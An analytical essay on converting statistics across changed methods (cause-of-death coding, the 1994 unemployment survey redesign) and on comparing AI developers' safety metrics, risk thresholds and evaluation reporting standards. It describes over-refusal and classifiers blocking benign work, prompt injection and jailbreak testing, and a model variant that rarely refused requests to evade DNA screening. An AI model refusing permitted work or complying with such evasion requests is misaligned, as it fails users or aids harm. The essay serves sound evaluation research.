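*Comparability ratio*, a reference entry from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the final national ratios. Among the causes it lists, influenza and pneumonia have the lowest ratio, 0.6974, and Alzheimer's disease has the highest, 1.5812. Coders were thus about 30 percent less likely to select influenza or pneumonia as the underlying cause under ICD-10 than under ICD-9.

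Most of that drop comes from a change to a single rule. In Part I of an American death certificate, the doctor lists the chain of conditions that led to death, with the one that started it on the lowest line. In Part II, the doctor adds other conditions that contributed. Coders normally take the condition on the lowest line of Part I as the underlying cause. Under Rule 3, if that condition is obviously a direct consequence of another condition anywhere on the certificate, coders select the other condition instead.

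Both revisions have this rule, but under ICD-10 coders treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions. For example, a patient with a wasting disease might catch pneumonia and die, and the doctor might write pneumonia in Part I of the death certificate and the wasting disease in Part II. An ICD-9 coder might well have recorded pneumonia as the cause of death, while an ICD-10 coder would be more likely to record the wasting disease. Deaths were also reclassified from pneumonia to stroke, cancer and complications of diabetes in this way.

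This also explains why a national ratio can be wrong for a particular group. The pneumonia ratio depends on how often certificates that mention pneumonia also mention something that could have caused it, which is probably more common for older people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 of 1,000 pneumonia deaths under the old rules are of older people, with a ratio of 0.67, and 100 are of younger people, with a ratio of 0.97. Under the new rules there would be 603 + 97 = 700 deaths, for an overall ratio of 0.70. Applying 0.70 to the younger group would give 70 deaths instead of 97. For this reason, CDC warns that its ratios may not be appropriate for figures by age, race or sex.

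Even a ratio of exactly 1.00 does not guarantee that a category contains the same deaths under both revisions. If 300 deaths leave the category and 300 others enter it, the total stays the same. The national total would still be comparable across the two revisions, but a figure for one age group or hospital might not be.

Another problem was that the researchers couldn't recode every record in time. The study covered 1,852,671 of the 2,314,690 deaths in 1996, or 80 percent, and the sample wasn't random. The coding software had rejected more than 450,000 certificates, including some for accidents and other external causes, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand before publication. Anderson and colleagues thought serious bias was unlikely, because the ratios depend on how deaths move between categories rather than on how common each cause is. For heart disease, the preliminary ratio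 of 0.9858 barely differs from the final 0.9852.

For motor vehicle deaths, however, Wisconsin used a preliminary ratio of 0.85, which converted 753 deaths in 1998 to 642 and made the 761 deaths in 1999 look like a 19 percent rise. With CDC's final ratio of 0.9527, the converted figure would have been 717 and the rise about 6 percent. The missing certificates are a likely reason for the difference. Conversion can be even less accurate for very small categories. The preliminary ratio for land transport accidents not involving motor vehicles was 14.13. It would have converted Wisconsin's nine such deaths in 1998 to 127, but there were only 32 in 1999. The state sensibly did not convert any count below 100.

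### Two surveys that exchanged methods

The US government calculates its unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey (CPS), in which interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. By the early 1990s, its questions were out of date. Interviewers began by asking anyone who seemed to be a homemaker whether she had spent most of the week keeping house or doing something else, and asked most other adults whether they had been working. Many people no longer understood "layoff" to mean a temporary break from a job. Fewer than 20 percent of respondents understood "last week" to mean Sunday to Saturday, as the statisticians intended, according to Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994*.

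In January 1994 the government introduced a new questionnaire, which interviewers read from computers. To measure its effect, statisticians had run a parallel survey from July 1992 to December 1993. Interviewers used the new method with a separate sample of about 12,000 households a month, while the main survey continued with the old method. Statisticians could not use double coding, because a person's answer to an old question doesn't reveal how that person would have answered the new one.

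During 1993 the unemployment rate in the parallel survey averaged 0.5 percentage points higher than in the main survey, with monthly differences between 0.1 and 0.7. Statisticians concluded that the redesign would raise the official rate by about that much. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the rate, then estimated the effects of other differences between the surveys, such as the population figures used for weighting and the share of interviews conducted from central telephone offices. Its best estimate was a combined increase of 0.56 points.

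As a further test, the statisticians switched the parallel survey to the old method in January 1994, when the main survey switched to the new one, and ran it until May. If the new method raised the unemployment rate, the parallel survey's rate should have been higher than the main survey's before January and lower afterward. Polivka and Miller's *The CPS after the Redesign* (1998) reports that the parallel survey's rate remained higher even with the old questionnaire. Something about the parallel survey other than its questions was therefore raising the rate.

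### How the exchange separates the two effects

Let M be the amount by which the new method raises the measured unemployment rate, and S the amount by which the parallel survey raises it whichever method interviewers use. Before the exchange, the parallel survey has both effects and the main survey has neither. Afterward, the parallel survey has only S and the main survey has only M. The difference between the surveys (parallel minus main) is therefore:

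before the exchange: D₁ = S + M

after the exchange: D₂ = S − M

Adding the equations removes M, and subtracting them removes S:

S = (D₁ + D₂) ÷ 2

M = (D₁ − D₂) ÷ 2

The following numbers are invented:

| | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Main survey | 6.0% (old method) | 6.0% (new method) |
| Parallel survey | 6.6% (new method) | 6.2% (old method) |
| Parallel minus main | 0.6 | 0.2 |

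Here S = (0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.4 and M = (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ 2 = 0.2. Without the exchange, statisticians would have attributed all 0.6 points to the new method, three times its true effect. Measured by the old method, unemployment fell from 6.0 to 5.8 percent, but the main survey shows 6.0 percent in both periods because the new method added 0.2 points to the later figure. The fall doesn't affect the calculation, because both surveys cover the same months and it cancels out of the difference between them.

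The lines in this example don't cross either, although the new method has a real effect, because they cross only if M is larger than S. From the actual lines, the statisticians could therefore conclude only that the parallel survey's own effect was at least as large as the new method's. The new method could still have had an effect.

The calculation also depends on assumptions that can't be fully tested with the data. M and S must each be the same before and after the exchange, and the old method must work in 1994 as it did in 1993. Polivka and Miller considered two alternatives in which the parallel survey has no effect of its own. If the old method produced different results after January 1994 than before, the new method would raise the rate by the full 0.6 points in the invented example. If instead the new method had a different effect after January 1994, it would lower the main survey's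 rate by 0.2 points. Depending on the assumptions, one could therefore conclude from the same four percentages that the new method raised unemployment a lot, raised it a little or lowered it.

Polivka and Miller preferred a separate survey effect partly because staff had tried hard to apply each method the same way in both periods. Supervisors also told focus groups that interviewers on the main survey handled more households and had less time to pursue people who didn't respond at first, while supervisors on the parallel survey had more time to deal with problems. People's memory of the questionnaire they had answered before the exchange might also have affected the results. In January 1994, 88 percent of the parallel survey's respondents had already answered the new questionnaire. If memory had mattered, the gap between the surveys should have shrunk or changed sign as new households replaced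 old ones, but it did neither between January and May.

### A small total effect and large effects on groups

Polivka and Miller used monthly data from October 1992 to May 1994 and accounted for the overlap between samples, since three-quarters of the households in each month's sample had also taken part the month before. They estimated that the parallel survey itself raised the unemployment rate by 0.41 percentage points. They estimated that the new method raised it by only 0.079 points, with a standard error of 0.076, so the true effect could easily have been zero. The resulting adjustment multiplied the rate by 1.009, an increase of about 1 percent. Other researchers used payroll figures and unemployment insurance claims to estimate what the old survey would have shown in 1994. They estimated that the new method and weights together changed the rate by about 0.08 points. The agreement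 is encouraging because their approach didn't rely on the parallel survey.

The article by Cohany and colleagues now carries a note that some of its estimates proved inaccurate. The arithmetic was correct, and the half-point difference between the surveys was real. Statisticians had put a lot of work into refining the estimate of that difference, but most of it came from how staff ran the trial. An AI developer that gave a new test procedure to a specially chosen team could likewise easily mistake the effect of the team's extra care for an effect of the procedure.

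The overall adjustment was tiny, but it also averaged over large changes for some groups. The multiplier for the unemployment rate was 1.52 for everyone aged 65 or older and 1.69 for men in that age group. Retired people had often complained that the old interview was irritating. With the new questionnaire, interviewers asked people who said they were retired whether they wanted a job, and asked those who did the questions about searching for work. This probably led more retired people to report that they had looked.

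The new method also raised the measured share of women with jobs by 0.84 points, or about 750,000 women, and lowered the share for men by 0.25 points. For women, the two surveys' lines did cross after the exchange. Under the old method, interviewers opened with a question about people's main activity, which may have made some respondents think that casual work didn't count. Under the new method, they no longer opened with that question, and they asked directly about work in family businesses.

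The apparent reasons for unemployment and its measured duration also shifted. The old rules classed job seekers who had only ever worked part time as new entrants to the labor market, while the new rules classed them as reentrants. Partly for this reason, the share of unemployed people classed as new entrants fell by 38 percent. The share unemployed for 15 weeks or more rose by 17 percent. Interviewers used to ask people each month how many weeks they had been looking for work, but only about a quarter of those unemployed two months in a row gave a second answer three to five weeks longer than the first. In the new survey, the computer added the four or five weeks between interviews automatically.

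Users also had to choose between adding a fixed number of percentage points to the old rate and multiplying it by a fixed factor. For older men, Polivka and Miller's estimates were 1.93 points or a factor of 1.69. At the 1993 average of 3.2 percent, the results are similar, at 5.1 and 5.4 percent. If the old rate had been 6 percent, addition would give 7.9 percent and multiplication 10.1 percent. Polivka and Miller recommend multiplication for comparisons over long periods because it allows for different levels of unemployment, but data from one short overlap can't show which method is right for rates far outside the range it covered. The government published the factors for researchers and left its official historical figures unchanged.

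### When to trust a conversion factor

A conversion factor is most reliable when it comes from measuring the same cases twice, changing only the definition or method. Death certificates suit this well because they don't change between readings, whereas people and the staff who question them do. When staff have to run the two procedures separately, they should swap procedures partway through and look for an independent estimate to check the result. The payroll and insurance figures made such a check possible in 1994.

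The cases also have to resemble the ones that users want to convert. Producers can test this by calculating the factor separately for different groups and dates. If the results are close, one factor is enough. If they vary as much as the Canadian correction did in 2020, or as the American multipliers did between age groups, users need separate factors or a full recalculation. Even a good factor becomes less reliable for years further from the change in method. CDC recommends its ratios for measuring the change from 1998 to 1999, when the revision took effect, and doctors may have filled in death certificates quite differently in 1980.

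Whether a factor is accurate enough depends on the question. An economist can ignore the 1994 redesign when checking whether the unemployment rate rose by three percentage points in a recession. But the correction for the redesign, 0.079 points with a standard error of 0.076, is too imprecise to show whether the rate moved by a tenth of a point between December 1993 and January 1994, even before allowing for sampling error in the two monthly rates.

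## What developers' safety reports measure

Statisticians had to work out which ICD-9 codes corresponded to each ICD-10 cause of death before they could compare deaths under the two systems. Comparing two AI developers' safety scores requires matching the definitions in their system cards in the same way. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies have since upgraded their models, Anthropic on November 9 and OpenAI on November 17, when it published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

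Companies also revise cards after publication. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had configured the earlier runs wrongly. The same day, it announced updates to some of its alignment tests, and it put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Anyone quoting an Astra score should give the date of the card version they used, just as an economist should say when a revised unemployment rate was published.

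### Harmful and harmless requests

For harmful requests, OpenAI now mainly reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with the company's safety policies. A model can comply by refusing or by giving only the harmless part of what the user wants. Anthropic's harmless response rate is similar. In the table, "not given" means that the company doesn't state the detail beside the result.

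| Field | OpenAI, harmful requests | Anthropic, harmful requests | OpenAI, harmless requests | Anthropic, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Safe completion rate | Harmless response rate | Helpfulness on legitimate requests | Over-refusal |
| Numerator | Cases with no disallowed response or action | Responses that do not facilitate harm | Not given | Refusals |
| Denominator | Conversations in its Production Benchmarks | Single-message harmful requests | Legitimate requests, especially sensitive or easily misread ones | Single-message benign requests on sensitive subjects |
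| Source of requests | Difficult cases from real use | Its standard set, tied to its Usage Policy | Not given | Its standard set |
| Attempts | Not given | One message | Not given | One message |
| Safeguards | None outside the model | System prompt on claude.ai, none through the API | Not given | System prompt on claude.ai, none through the API |
| Comparison | Absolute rate, beside earlier models | Absolute rate, beside earlier models | Relative, on a chart with earlier models | Absolute rate |

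OpenAI judges responses against its policies but doesn't say beside the result whether a person or a program judged them. Anthropic's grading of harmful requests is deliberately conservative.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates on harmful requests would measure different things even if both companies used the same grader. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Anthropic uses a standard set of single messages. The same model could easily score 90 percent on OpenAI's conversations and 99 percent on Anthropic's messages. Readers can tell from the definitions that the two sets differ in difficulty, but not by how many points. To measure the gap, someone would have to run both sets on one model or do experiments that change one condition at a time.

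Even within OpenAI's card, the safeguards in place differ from test to test. The company ran the Production Benchmarks on the model alone, but left its protections for teenagers on when it tested how the model treats users under 18. For difficult conversations about self-harm and violence, it also tested the model with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. An "OpenAI safety score" could therefore describe the model alone in one table and something closer to the finished product in another.

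The main metric's name has also changed. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI called it "not_unsafe" and defined it as the absence of disallowed output. The September definition covers "response and actions". The new wording may only describe the same check more clearly, or the grader may now also penalize a model that writes a harmless reply while taking a harmful action. A statistical office would state whether the metric now counts something different and, if so, add a break flag to the series.

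Anthropic and OpenAI appear to count different faults in responses to harmless requests. Anthropic defines over-refusal as refusing to respond to benign prompts. OpenAI looks for refusals and for excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats. If a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous and gets the correct answer under three paragraphs of warnings, OpenAI's evaluation could mark the model down, but the response would not be an over-refusal under Anthropic's definition.

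False positive rates for classifiers that block exchanges are also hard to compare, because developers can define a false positive differently. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, and defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. It also chose a wide safety margin, so the classifiers still block some benign or borderline work. A legitimate request that Anthropic has decided to block might not count as a false positive under its definition. A competitor that counted every blocked legitimate request would report a higher rate for identical behavior.

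The choice of safeguards can change a result completely, as the biosecurity organization SecureBio found when it tested OpenAI's newest flagship before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants that shared one underlying model. One test consists of requests for help evading screening, presumably the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the biological classifiers off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Within a few weeks of testing, someone could therefore have truthfully reported that GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none of these requests or all of them, depending on the variant.

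### Two injection rates below half a percent

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions for the model, for instance in a web page or file it reads while working for a user. OpenAI reports results for such attacks and for two kinds of jailbreak test. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5, gives a figure for attacks on the model while it writes code.

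| Field | OpenAI, static jailbreaks | OpenAI, multi-turn jailbreaks | OpenAI, indirect prompt injection | Anthropic, coding prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Refusal rate | Worst-case defender success rate | Defender success rate | Adaptive-attack success |
| Numerator | Attacks that the model refused | Cases with no unsafe help in any of n attempts | Queries in which the model withstood the attack | Successful attacks |
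| Denominator | All attacks in a fixed set | Not given | All queries to the model | Attempts or scenarios, unclear |
| Source of attacks | Attacker models | Adaptive attackers based on internal tests | Automated attacker called GPT-Red | Adaptive attacker |
| Attempts | Not given | A budget of n, which OpenAI varies | Not given; OpenAI averages over queries | 200 per scenario |
| Safeguards | Production safeguards off | Production safeguards off | Not given | Not given with the figure |
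| Grader | Not given | Not given, but scores depend on whether help is meaningful | Not given | Not given with the figure |
| Comparison | Absolute, beside earlier models | Absolute, beside earlier models | Absolute, beside an earlier score | Absolute, beside Claude Opus 4.8 |

In OpenAI's multi-turn evaluation, the model succeeds only if it holds out in all n attempts. Subtracting its success rate from 100 percent therefore gives an any-of-n attack success rate, the term other researchers use.

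OpenAI reports that its success rate against prompt injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent with GPT-6 Astra, so attacks worked in 0.21 percent of queries. Digital Applied reports an attack success rate of 0.41 percent for Anthropic's model, down from 2.09 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The two figures look comparable, and a reader could conclude that OpenAI's model is about half as vulnerable as Anthropic's.

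That might be right if 0.41 percent is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. But it might instead be the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. In that case, OpenAI's figure has to cover 200 attempts too. If every attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.0021)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.34

or 34 percent, more than 80 times Anthropic's figure. The answer to "which model is more vulnerable?" therefore depends on a denominator that the headline number leaves out.

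Independence is an extreme assumption, because some attacks almost never work however often an attacker repeats them. A similar problem appears in SRE-Bench, a capability test in which models try to work out a program's logic without seeing its source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, from an Italian website, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7 percent within four. If attempts were independent and tasks equally hard, it would have solved about 96 percent within four. The gap is presumably because most of the tasks it failed once were too hard for it. For the same reason, the true any-of-200 rate for OpenAI's model could be far below 34 percent, and only records of repeated attempts could show how far.

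Even with matching denominators, the two figures would cover different attacks. Anthropic's figure concerns coding, while OpenAI's covers indirect injection more generally. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra against prompt injection, then measured the result with GPT-Red's automated tests. A model trained against one attacker may do less well against an unfamiliar one. To address this in its static jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. It also held out the multi-turn attackers. Those results are better evidence of general resistance than the 99.79 percent figure.

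### Capability tests with and without people

Developers report dangerous-capability results in more varied units than they do refusal rates. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, quotes results from exercises in which teams worked with Claude Mythos 5.2 on scientific problems. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths.

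| Field | Time estimate | Participants' opinion | Feasibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 15 working days | 13 of 16 in the bacteriophage scenario, 14 of 16 in the rare-earth scenario | No report above 3 out of 10 |
| What it measures | Time needed to reproduce the submissions without the model | Share who thought the task impossible within 16 hours without the model | How feasible the submitted plans were |
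| Judge | Graders | The participants | Graders |
| Comparison | 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5 | None quoted | All reports to date |

Sixteen hours is two ordinary working days, so the graders' estimate implies a large time saving. But nobody observed that saving, and the participants were also guessing, since they had not attempted the same task without the model. Anthropic could measure the saving more directly by giving some teams the task without the model, if it could recruit enough of them. The feasibility scores suggest that the model helped less. The best report came from a team of bacteriophage experts, but no plan looked very workable. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as finding that the model made pervasive errors of judgment and overestimated how new its ideas were.

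None of these figures corresponds in an obvious way to a percentage of correct answers on a biology test, so a competitor with a score of 80 percent can't convert it into working days. Even if two developers reported working days, they would need similar tasks, similar teams and graders who agree on what an unaided expert can do for their figures to be comparable.

Anthropic tested its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark for which OpenAI's models also have published scores, so the two companies' results are nearly comparable. In noze's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 42.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3 percent, against 30.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 22.0 percent for Claude Opus 5. A shared benchmark fixes the tasks and the rule for success, so the numerator and denominator should be defined the same way if everyone used the same version. Elicitation could still differ in the number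 of attempts, the tools and the computing budget.

The name "Fable 5.1" also needs checking. Fable's safeguards block many cybersecurity tasks, so it would probably score lower than Mythos, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic lists ExploitGym among the tests on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5, and noze points out that the highest cyber scores come from models without production safeguards. If the 30.4 percent belongs to Mythos, the comparison with OpenAI's models is fairly like for like and would support the view that Astra is better at these tasks, although a larger computing budget could account for some of its 12-point lead. The 0.1-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's model is too small to rank them.

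### Do the companies' risk levels correspond?

Companies use test results to help set risk levels, which determine the safeguards they require. If "High" at one company meant the same as "CB-1" at another, readers could compare models without comparing every test. A concordance table between the levels would first have to separate the different uses of "critical". At OpenAI, Critical is the capability level above High. Google DeepMind calls all of its capability thresholds critical capability levels, so the word doesn't indicate how high a threshold is. Anthropic reports that it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, using the word to describe weaknesses in its safeguards.

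Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are also hard to compare with OpenAI's High and Critical levels because they name sets of protections. For example, longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* describes that model's release in April 2026 under the AI Safety Level 3 Deployment and Security Standard. The natural counterparts of High and Critical are Anthropic's capability thresholds, such as CB-1 and CB-2.

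In the table below, most of OpenAI's definitions come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The Critical level for cybersecurity is based on OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra, and the third column is based on Anthropic's September card.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Correspondence |
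|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | High: meaningful help for people with a basic relevant background | CB-1: meaningful help for a person with a basic technical background | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Close between OpenAI and Anthropic |
| New weapons | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can make a known or new one without people | CB-2: the model functionally replaces rare expert talent | No separate level | Partial |
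| Cyberattacks | Critical: the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Results reported separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Partial at best |
| AI research | High: equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Comparison with human researchers and with current trends | AI progress becomes substantially faster than historical rates | Different baselines |

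OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 describe nearly the same event for biological and chemical weapons. Both involve a person with modest training, a known weapon and meaningful help from the model. The companies' current judgments are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates its newest models High in this area, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1. But this is weak evidence because neither company has classified the other's model. They could still disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help.

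Google DeepMind's threshold for the same weapons depends on expected harm as well as on how much the model helps. Suppose a model makes one difficult step much easier, but an attacker still can't obtain the materials. OpenAI or Anthropic might find the help meaningful, while Google DeepMind might conclude that it adds little expected harm. The same model could therefore reach one developer's threshold but not another's, even if neither made an error.

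The higher levels correspond less well. A model might help a leading virologist develop something she couldn't have developed alone, but be unable to replace her on a team. It would meet OpenAI's Critical definition but not Anthropic's CB-2. A model connected to laboratory equipment that could make a known weapon from start to finish would also be Critical, but CB-2 concerns the scarce expertise needed for new weapons. Conversely, a model that could replace the virologist might add little to what she can already do, and so meet CB-2 but not Critical. A concordance table could list the two levels as related, but a reader couldn't infer one from the other.

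OpenAI and Anthropic use different baselines to judge how much a model speeds up AI research. OpenAI's High level compares the model's effect with conditions in 2024, so the standard stays fixed as tools improve. Anthropic judged the risk from Mythos 5.1 low partly because its effect on the speed of the company's research was "in line with current trends". If the trend is upward, a model can match it even when research is much faster than in 2024. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached one of its thresholds for autonomy. He cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI models, that AI has made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in this category, but not its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol. Readers can't tell from the two companies' labels which of their models speeds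 up research more.

A developer can also assign a risk level as a precaution, without finding that the model has reached it. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, although they ranged from a flagship to a small, cheap model. A company that waited for clear evidence might have assigned the smallest model a lower level. A metadata field could record whether a model demonstrably reached its level or the company applied it as a precaution.

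Readers also usually can't work backward from a level to a score. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and it scored within the range associated with the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for it to separate them, and because the targets were simulated people. That decision is reasonable, but it means the score alone did not determine the level. On biology, Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2 but asks what number would have changed that conclusion.

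OpenAI's November card groups its biological tests by purpose, with separate headings for tests of the High level, tests of the Critical level and "additional informational assessments". If every developer labeled its tests this way, readers could see which results influenced a decision. To build a concordance between two companies' thresholds, though, assessors would have to apply both sets of thresholds to the same models, including some that fall between levels. At present, a careful concordance table would have only one usable line, matching High to CB-1 for known biological and chemical weapons.

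### Why developers write their own tests

One practical reason developers don't use a common set of tests is that they enforce different rules. OpenAI grades responses against its own safety policies, which set stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders. Anthropic tests requests connected with its Usage Policy, and lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code while blocking other cybersecurity work. If another developer prohibited looking for vulnerabilities, its model would correctly refuse requests that Fable should answer. A common test would have to either penalize one model for following its developer's policy or leave out the cases on which policies differ.

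Tests also become too easy. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because recent models scored so high on the older ones that the results barely changed. It has dropped two older prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", for the same reason. Its tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions may also be dropped, since Astra scores 99.99 percent on them. Statistical offices rarely have this problem, because unemployment doesn't fall so low that a survey can no longer measure it usefully.

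A test built from one model's failures is useful for improving that model, but it distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose models A and B each mishandle 10 percent of 10,000 requests, and their failures are unrelated. A's developer builds a test from the 1,000 requests that A got wrong. On that test A scores zero, while B, which is no safer overall, scores about 90 percent. A test built from B's failures would reverse the result. In practice the difference would be smaller, because some requests are hard for every model and the same model may answer differently on another try.

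The same effect can exaggerate a developer's progress. If B is A's successor, safety appears to have improved from zero to 90 percent, although the two models are equally safe on the full set of requests. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and static jailbreak tests both target earlier models' weaknesses, so some of the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra may come from how the company chose the items. Scoring a random sample of ordinary requests alongside the hard ones would help readers judge how much.

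Leakage is another reason to keep tests private. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, and Anthropic, for instance, uses its own crawler to collect public web pages. A published test, or a discussion of its answers, can end up in the training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. OpenAI's attack tests show that a company can also train on something close to its private tests, so its held-out attackers are important. After publishing the Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment evaluations it had created after training the model.

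Private tests make it harder for outsiders to see what a developer counts, but a company has less reason to keep a test private after retiring it. OpenAI could publish items from the prompt-injection tests it has dropped, after removing any that would help an attacker. Publishing them would not threaten its current scores, and other developers could run the same items and compare graders.

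## Audits of missing documentation and the reporting standards proposed for AI tests

Many cells in the tables comparing OpenAI's tests with Anthropic's are marked "not given", often for the grader, the number of attempts or the safeguards. Researchers have counted such gaps more systematically by checking published results against lists of required fields. Some of these lists are meant for people who write reports, and others for computers that collect results from many places.

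### From general cards to a scored checklist

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on problems in how AI tests are reported and explained why existing reporting forms don't solve them. The original model card predates general-purpose models and has no dedicated place for safety tests. Datasheets describe datasets, and BenchmarkCards describe a test but don't summarize how one model did on many tests.

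Dhar and colleagues proposed their own card and filled in examples from public documents. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model, the safety section has one result, a score of 80.6 on a test called Tülu 3 Safety. The metric is listed as "N.A.", so a reader can't tell whether 80.6 is a share of refusals, a share of harmless responses or an average of several tests. For a small Qwen model, every safety field is "N.A."

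Official advice tends to be general. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to state a test's intent and context of use, and to document its metrics, datasets and protocols. A developer could follow that advice with anything from a three-sentence summary to a thirty-page report.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is much more specific about how much to report. It is a reporting standard for benchmarks (tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks) that measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria for the standard, in six groups.

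| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; who or what graded the answers; how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version; safeguards active; how testers drew out its best performance |
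| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score; uncertainty; number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why a human comparison would not suit the test |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would overturn the conclusion; time allowed for interpreting results before release |

A report earns 0.5 points for meeting a criterion's "minimum", 1 point for also giving the further details the criterion requires, and 0 otherwise. For example, if people graded the answers, a report that states the graders mostly agreed earns 0.5, and one that also gives a suitable statistic of agreement earns 1.

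The information has to be in the report itself. If the paper that introduced a benchmark gives human scores and the developer's report leaves them out, the developer gets no credit for them. This is stricter than ordinary academic practice, where a citation would be enough, but it keeps a figure with the facts readers need to interpret it.

Some details would be dangerous to publish, such as a question about how to modify a pathogen. A developer can black out parts of a sample question, or leave sensitive details out and give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute. The report then includes a statement from that body, which McCaslin and colleagues call an attestation, and the developer loses no points. Readers still can't check the details, so the value of an attestation depends on how independent and competent the body is.

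STREAM scores only the reporting, so a developer could get a perfect score by fully describing a badly designed test, though readers could then see its flaws. The first version also doesn't cover jailbreak tests or trials that compare people working with and without a model's help, although McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to be useful for other kinds of test.

### Three reports from spring 2025

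*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), the first audit with this checklist, is now more than a year old. It covered OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three auditors had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and the group then settled disagreements by discussion or, occasionally, by vote. They invited each company's safety team to object before finalizing the scores.

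Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, since a test normally has either human or automated grading and either has a human baseline or doesn't. That leaves 23. Of these, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, including 8 that were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating concretely what would prove the conclusions wrong.

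The figure of 16 combines the best entry for each criterion from any test in any report, so it makes all three companies' reporting look more complete than it was. Single tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The auditors also deliberately chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. Some other companies had published too little to be worth scoring.

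Two examples show why the missing items matter. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but showed none of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. A high score would be more worrying if they required planning.

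The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the audit is best used as a baseline for later comparisons. Some practices have clearly moved closer to STREAM. For example, OpenAI's November 2026 card groups its biological tests by purpose. Someone would have to score the new cards in full to find out whether reporting has improved overall.

### One record format for every test

STREAM relies on people reading reports, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) defines a schema, a fixed set of machine-readable fields, and collects results from leaderboards, papers and testing software into one database. In May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from 31 formats.

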